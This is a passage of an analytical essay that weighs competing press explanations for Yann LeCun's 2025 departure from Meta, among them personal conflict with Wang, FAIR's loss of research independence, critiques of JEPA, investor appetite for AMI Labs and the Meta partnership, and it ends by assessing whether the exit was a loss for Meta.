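After the Financial Times interview, more writers blamed personal conflict. Landymore wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that LeCun left mostly because of his fraught relationship with Zuckerberg and Wang. Marcus, a more surprising ally, took LeCun's side in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, writing, "By sidelining LeCun, Zuck and Wang made it impossible for LeCun to stay."

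Landymore's version goes beyond the interview it is based on. He describes Wang as "bossing LeCun around", which LeCun specifically denied, and writes that Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop Meta's LLM, although other teams built Llama. LeCun also told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg liked his research. Marcus's sympathy is more credible because he had no reason to flatter an old opponent, but he was commenting from outside Meta and offered no new evidence about what had happened there.

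If reporting to Wang was the main grievance, one would expect trouble in July, but that month LeCun said publicly that nothing about his job had changed. He then worked under Wang for about half a year, including the weeks after he announced his exit, and might have stayed longer if the news had not leaked. According to eWeek, the Financial Times reported that he would leave "in the coming months".

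The delay does not rule out Wang as a reason LeCun left, because people in senior jobs usually arrange the next one before they resign, and a new company takes longer to arrange than a new job. But it does make it less likely that LeCun quit abruptly out of wounded pride at having a 28-year-old boss. He had previously worked under Cox, who, like Wang, was not a researcher, without any known complaint.

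"Sidelining" is a better description than "bossing around", and there is some evidence for it. Quartz reported that during its recruiting drive, before Zhao's appointment, Meta offered the role of chief scientist, which was LeCun's title, to another senior researcher, who turned it down. The offer may have been for the new lab only, as Zhao's job was, but it suggests that Zuckerberg wanted a second scientific leader from the start.

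Gizmodo's *Yann LeCun Leaves Meta to Create 'Independent Entity'* repeats Bloomberg's claim that Meta had begun to keep LeCun out of view and put its recent hires forward instead. This may have mattered more than his place on the organisation chart. According to the Journal's sources, he spent his time on his own projects and travelling to conferences, where he talked about Meta's AI glasses and his own ideas. He managed nobody's LLM work, so being Meta's public scientist was a large part of his job. If Meta no longer wanted him in that role, he had little left there except his research, which depended on FAIR.

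### A laboratory losing its protection

The dates best fit the explanation that FAIR was no longer a safe place for research that might take ten years to produce results. Olson made this argument too. She thought the change of manager would have annoyed LeCun, but that Meta's move "away from fundamental research and toward products" was a bigger shift.

If she is right, LeCun's discontent should have grown as FAIR lost its independence, and it seems to have. In July he still wrote that FAIR's mission was unchanged. In August Wang required FAIR to serve TBD Lab. By September, after the new review of papers, LeCun was reportedly considering giving up his post, and within two months he was talking to investors.

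LeCun has since given much the same account himself. In his 2026 talk at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he recalled that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab as a bridge between FAIR and the Llama teams, and that FAIR was then pulled into its short-term goals. French Tech Journal reports that talk of restricting publications was the other factor in his decision to leave. He had not mentioned publication rules to Heikkilä, so this supports what The Information's unnamed sources had said the previous autumn. It is still a recollection, though, and research freedom is a flattering reason for a scientist to give for leaving.

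Despite their timing, the layoffs of 22 October are unlikely to have prompted LeCun's decision to leave, though losing colleagues may have confirmed a decision he had already half made. The cuts were spread across FAIR, AI products and AI infrastructure, as PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures* explains, and not all of those affected were researchers, although Olson wrote that Meta had laid off 600 researchers from LeCun's unit. LeCun's reported doubts also came before the cuts. In October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said he had been "not making friends" at Meta by predicting that world models would replace today's LLMs within three to five years.

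This explanation is incomplete because FAIR had been losing people and influence since 2022, and LeCun had put up with it. As late as April 2025 he was defending the laboratory against former colleagues who said it was dying. In the second half of 2025, however, FAIR had to start answering to the people building LLMs. Before then, it had fewer resources than the LLM group but was separate from it. Wang and the disagreement about LLMs therefore also help explain the departure, since a research director who shared LeCun's views could have run the same reorganisation very differently.

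Meta had enough money for both kinds of work. Olson noted that it had earned about $62 billion the previous year and held $44.5 billion in cash, so it was one of the few companies that could afford to wait for a breakthrough. FAIR's reduced position was a choice about priorities by a chief executive who thought Meta was losing a race.

### Had his research produced too little?

LeCun's critics questioned how much Meta would lose. Improve the News, a site that sets opposing views of a story side by side, carried an unsigned argument that his exit was overdue: "No one can point to anything Yann LeCun did to boost Meta's revenue".

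This judgment is unfair to LeCun's twelve years at Meta. The company's products had used FAIR's research for years, which brought in some revenue, though nobody can say how much. The judgment is more accurate about world models, because Meta had no product based on them when he left.

Marcus made the complaint more carefully. He wrote that several years of work on JEPA at Meta had left LeCun with "not a whole lot to show for it", only a handful of papers. He thinks a world model must contain explicit knowledge about time, space, causes and objects that a system can look up and reason with, and he sees JEPA as another neural network whose contents nobody can inspect. V-JEPA 2 successfully controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, which suggests that such a network can still learn something useful about objects. But its tasks were simple, and Marcus was right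 that Meta could not have built a business on them.

But Marcus offered this as a reason to doubt that AMI Labs would succeed, not as the reason LeCun left Meta. No report has said that Meta asked him to go, and if Meta had thought his work worthless, it would have had no reason to want access to its results. The lack of products more plausibly explains why Meta did so little to keep him. Zuckerberg was reportedly prepared to offer individual recruits hundreds of millions of dollars that year, and there is no report of a comparable effort to keep LeCun.

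LeCun blames Meta for the same lack of products. He told MIT Technology Review that FAIR had been extremely successful at research but that Meta had been less successful at turning that research into technology people could use. He and his critics agree that the research did not reach products, and the dates cannot show who was at fault.

### Investors ready to pay for an alternative

Some writers focused on where LeCun was going. Fast Company suggested that visionary research "may increasingly find its home in independent ventures" and in partnerships with universities. LeCun agreed, telling Heikkilä that the most fertile ground was now the "neolab", a start-up that does fundamental research. He named Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines as good examples, though he joked that Safe Superintelligence's investors "have no idea what they do".

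Money made his departure easier. By 14 November the Journal had reported that he was recruiting colleagues and speaking to investors about a start-up. No source gives the date of his first conversation with investors, so it is unclear whether they approached him or he approached them. He also had a selling point that did not depend on Meta. He told MIT Technology Review that companies and governments wanted an advanced AI developer that was neither American nor Chinese.

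Yet investors were already funding AI start-ups with famous founders in September 2024, when Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion and World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to build world models, announced $230 million. LeCun was at least as famous as their founders and could probably have raised a large sum then. If only a lack of funding had been holding him back, he could have left a year earlier.

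LeCun's belief in world models gave him something to build, investors made it affordable, and the changes at FAIR took away his reason to build it at Meta. The first two were in place by 2024, but the changes at FAIR came in 2025, so they are the most likely reason he left when he did. Without the other two, though, he might have gone back to his university.

### Why Meta was announced as a partner

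LeCun's memo to colleagues on 19 November supports the idea of an orderly separation rather than a quarrel. In it, according to Gizmodo, he wrote that Meta would be his company's partner and would be able to use what it developed. On this reading, Meta kept a link to research it no longer wanted to run, and LeCun gained the freedom to sell it elsewhere.

Neither side explained the arrangement, but their likely motives are clear. Access to the results would let Meta benefit at little expense if LeCun turned out to be right, and a partnership made his departure look less like a defeat. LeCun may have needed rights to work he had done at Meta, and he was about to hire people from FAIR, which is easier with a former employer's goodwill. Gizmodo compared the plan to the close ties between other AI companies, such as Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI, but the comparison is limited because Meta bought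 no stake in AMI Labs.

News of LeCun's departure first came out through a leak, and the details of the partnership were still open eight days later. If both sides had planned the separation, they would probably have prepared an announcement and settled the terms. By December, LeCun had told a journalist that the head of Meta's AI division was inexperienced. Neither company announced a contract with the other in the following year.

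The partnership is better evidence of how the two sides wanted to part than of why they did. It rules out the most hostile accounts of the split. If Zuckerberg had regarded LeCun as an enemy, he would hardly have let Meta confirm the plan, and LeCun still said at VivaTech in 2026 that he was on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

### Loss or relief for Meta?

Observers who saw the exit as a loss worried mainly about the long term. PYMNTS called it a blow to Meta's AI ambitions, and eWeek asked whether rapid deployment would come "at the expense of innovation itself". Olson made the strongest claim, writing that Meta's quarterly earnings would not suffer but that the company "won't invent whatever comes next after LLMs".

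Investors showed little alarm. eWeek reported that Meta's shares fell 1.2% after the news, while *Meta’s Top AI Scientist Is Quitting as Zuckerberg’s Spending Spree Sputters* (Landymore) put the fall at nearly 3%. Both figures are much smaller than the 11% the shares had lost in a day after the October results, when Meta warned of higher spending.

Semafor made the strongest case that Meta could do without LeCun. It thought he was probably right about LLMs and superintelligence, but that this hardly mattered to Meta. The word "superintelligence" in the new division's name was "really just marketing", and Meta, like every large technology company, now needed good LLMs. On that reasoning, LeCun's departure spared Meta the embarrassment of a chief AI scientist who told audiences that LLMs were a dead end.

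So far, Meta's results in 2026 fit this view better than Olson's. Five months after the news of LeCun's departure, Wang's team released Muse Spark, which Ars Technica called Meta's "most credible AI model yet". His departure explains little of that, because the team had started work in the summer of 2025 and he had never had the authority to slow it down. It did remove a public contradiction between the company's spending and the views of its best-known scientist.

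Olson had also warned that the industry's spending on LLMs could be a huge waste if developers failed to improve the models much further. Developers improved them a great deal in 2026, especially in mathematics and programming, so the bet she called groupthink looks much better now than it did in November 2025.

Her prediction about Meta is still open. The company has lost several of the people who built V-JEPA 2, and some of them have continued that research at AMI Labs. If world models turn out to be what comes next, Meta will probably have to buy or copy them from others, unless the access LeCun promised in his memo proves valuable.
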